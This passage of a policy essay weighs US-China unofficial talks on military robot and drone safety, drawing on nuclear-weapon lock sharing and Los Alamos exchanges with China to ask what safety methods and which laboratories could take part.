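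If a Chinese patrol drone with a navigation fault flew over an American base, Beijing could report that the fault began at 14:10, that it affected one drone and that operators had ordered the drone home. These details would not reveal how the drone navigates. It would be important to send the report quickly. Dong Ting notes in the same collection that one message from Moscow during the Cuban Missile Crisis took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. The two superpowers set up a hotline the next year.

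The sender could also lie. A government that had sent the drone to spy on the base could report a navigation fault, and the receiver would have no quick way to check. Qi's channel is meant to clarify what is happening, not to settle blame, which is probably all a first message can do. But if one side used the channel to cover up a deliberate flight and the other found out, neither would trust the next message.

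Safety filters show how the same method can be safe to share in one form and dangerous in another. Anyone can read the barrier condition in a journal. A filter tuned for a particular aircraft also contains facts about that aircraft. Suppose a drone is flying straight toward a boundary at 50 meters per second, and its filter waits until it is 300 meters away before starting a level turn that just avoids crossing. The radius of the turn can then be no more than 300 meters, so the sideways acceleration must be at least:

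v² / r = 50² / 300 ≈ 8.3 meters per second squared

This is slightly less than the acceleration of gravity. An enemy designing a missile to catch the drone would want to know this value. Two air forces could therefore discuss the formula and how it fails, but would have good reason to keep the tuned numbers secret.

Sharing guardrail code is riskiest if the code comes from a real military system. Its rules would reveal what the robot may and may not do, and an enemy could look for actions that no rule covers. A rival who contributed code could also leave a gap on purpose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification software in public and paying people who find flaws, and the same approach would suit civilian guardrails. RoboGuard and RoboSafe are already published, so experts could discuss their failures at a track-two meeting without revealing much new information.

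IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide for organizers of unofficial talks, warns that participants could disclose computer code or unintentionally reveal how advanced their country's offensive AI is. An engineer who says "our drones no longer have that problem" reveals progress to a rival, even without explaining how the problem was solved.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Supporters of safety talks often point out that nuclear rivals have helped each other before. In the most important case, in the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code.

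The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this decision in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). As Bucknall and colleagues summarize his findings, both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing an accidental detonation, and the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing how their warheads worked. Ding contrasts this with later cases, when the technology was more complex and the United States withheld it from China and Pakistan. Complex devices are hard to describe on paper, so the people who understand them may have to work side by side for months, during which they can reveal other secrets.

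China had asked for help with the locks much earlier, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought back a request for the technology. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was debatable, because the treaty's ban on assistance applies to helping states without nuclear weapons, and China had tested one in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

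Withholding the locks may not have kept them from China. By 1994, Hecker and others at Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped China with them. They also concluded that China's warheads probably lacked "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a plane crash. Hecker, then the laboratory's director, wanted to discuss weapon safety with the Chinese. The State Department limited the program to less sensitive subjects, mainly nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials.

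Under that narrower program, American and Chinese specialists demonstrated a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. The technology protected both countries from thieves and terrorists without improving the performance of warheads.

The precedent fits some robot safety methods much better than others. The basic lock resembles the barrier formula, which one expert can explain to another in an afternoon, while the later locks are more like a filter tuned to a fighter jet. An emergency stop that works under jamming might be a good modern equivalent of the lock, because its main purpose is to prevent an action that nobody ordered.

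Unlike a lock on a nuclear warhead, a filter that prevents drone crashes can also help more weapons reach their targets. Governments would also find it harder to keep robot safety work among themselves. Private companies and universities develop much of AI, as Edelman observed, and no state has a monopoly on it. While an agreement between two nuclear laboratories covered nearly everyone who knew how to build the weapon, one between two drone laboratories would leave out most of the people who write robot software.

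### Whether defense laboratories should take part

The best reason to invite defense laboratories is that their researchers have seen the failures. A retired diplomat can discuss whether an accident might start a war, but is unlikely to know, as the people who ran the X-62A tests do, that a jet can exceed its g-force limits even when every command from its safety filter is correct. Their Chinese counterparts presumably know similar things that no university has published.

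The nuclear exchanges support this argument. American weapons scientists inferred weaknesses in Chinese warhead safety after talking with the people responsible for the warheads. Hecker found the Chinese scientists candid and much like his own colleagues. He believes that the exchanges gave Washington one of its few views into China's nuclear program and that more of them might have helped lead to arms control. He is well informed but not neutral, since he helped create the program and regretted its end.

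His account also contains much of the case against such exchanges. Of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990, three worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis. Agnew had earlier brought home rock samples from the test tunnels for Los Alamos to study, which could help American experts interpret the seismic waves from Chinese tests. The Chinese let him take the samples, but the episode shows how easily a friendly visit can also be used to gather intelligence.

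China learned from the visits too. Hecker argues that its scientists were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, because this knowledge would stay useful for longer. China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Similarly, if American robotics engineers showed a Chinese military laboratory how they plan flight tests and trace failures, the laboratory could use those methods for any weapon it built.

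Scientists who speak truthfully about safety may still leave out work that increases military capability. In October 1994 the academy's scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week the academy carried out a test that, according to later research Hecker cites, was meant to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead. China did test a safer explosive in 1996, so the scientists had told the truth about part of the program.

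A scientist at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology or the US Air Force Research Laboratory needs permission to attend and cannot easily disown what their military wants. If scientists from both attended, the meeting would be unofficial in name only, and the governments would lose much of the deniability that makes track two useful. In the 1990s, an oversight group with officials from six American agencies and offices supervised the nuclear exchanges, and Hecker says that the laboratories lost their close ties with China's weapons scientists as a result.

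A scandal could also end cooperation beyond the talks themselves. In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs, and cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended, although the accusations concerned espionage in general and did not show that the laboratories' exchange program had leaked the designs. A recent congressional report on Chinese access to Energy Department research reminds Hecker of the Cox report. The Chinese academy is now on the Section 1286 list.

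Some nuclear talks have taken a middle course between these positions by bringing technical experts together to discuss threats from a common enemy. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical projects that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on dangers such as terrorism. In July 2026, with official engagement stalled, experts from research centers and technical institutes in China and the United States met near Beijing to discuss nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), the American nonprofit that co-hosted the meeting.

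A robot safety dialogue could copy this arrangement. Civilian universities would host it, and retired engineers from defense laboratories would attend without their former employers' data. The agenda could start with how to define a robot incident, what the first message after one should contain, and published tests that both sides could run at home. Laboratories still working on weapons could send written comments that their governments had cleared. The talks would leave out much of what those laboratories know, including most of the failures in their unpublished tests. But they would be much easier to defend in Washington and Beijing than a visit to a drone laboratory, and they would give each side a reason to find out whether the other answers its messages honestly.
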